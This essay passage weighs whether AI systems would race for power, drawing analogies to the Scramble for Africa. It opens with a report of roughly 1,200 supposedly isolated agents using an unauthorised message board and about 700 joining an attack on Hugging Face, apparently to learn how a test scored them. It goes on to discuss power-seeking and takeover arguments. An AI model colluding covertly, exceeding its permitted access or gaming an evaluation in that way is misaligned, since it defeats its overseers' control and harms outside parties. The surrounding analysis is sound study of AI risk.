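OpenAI's agents cooperated a great deal in their attack on Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

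The incident counts against assuming that AI systems will be rivals by default. The agents found a way to communicate that nobody had given them and used it to work together. But they all came from one company, and one agent's success at learning about the scoring probably did not hurt the others. The incident is therefore better evidence about agents from the same developer than about systems from different companies that want the same chips. It resembles the attempt by two French expeditions to meet on the upper Nile more than a deal between Britain and Germany. Even though the agents shared a developer, about 500 of them did not join the attack.

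### Whether AI systems would have separate interests

The comparison fails if AI systems never have lasting goals. Britain had the same broad interests in Africa for decades, whereas a copy of a language model may run for a few minutes and then stop. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists the objections that advanced AI might remain a tool under human control, or might develop goals without seeking power to achieve them. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges a common argument that we should expect AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

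Carlsmith concedes that he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future, and that many useful tasks are short. But companies also want AI to do some tasks that require planning further ahead, such as helping a business grow over five years. Training could also produce long-term goals by accident. For example, a system trained to avoid harm might come to care about harm in the distant future. These replies show that lasting goals are possible, but not that they are common or strong enough to cause conflict.

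It is also unclear what would count as one racer. Carlsmith suggests treating each running copy of a model as a separate AI, though he admits this may have odd results. If a million copies pursue the same goal, they are more like one European power than a million. If each seeks power for itself, there could be far more racers than in the Scramble, and most would be too weak to matter alone.

Another objection on the 80,000 Hours list is that not all capable people seek power dangerously. Most people get what they want more easily through work and trade, and AI systems might too. However, people are roughly equal in strength and live under laws that others enforce. Europeans had traded with African states for centuries but still turned to conquest once it became easy. If AI systems became much more powerful than people, a history of peaceful trade might offer people little protection.

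AI systems without goals of their own could also race if they act for people who are already rivals. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Other diners then can't get a table, which gives them a reason to get assistants that book even faster. A company could use similar agents to reserve chips or electricity. The rivalry would then be between the people instructing the agents, who could still tell them to stop.
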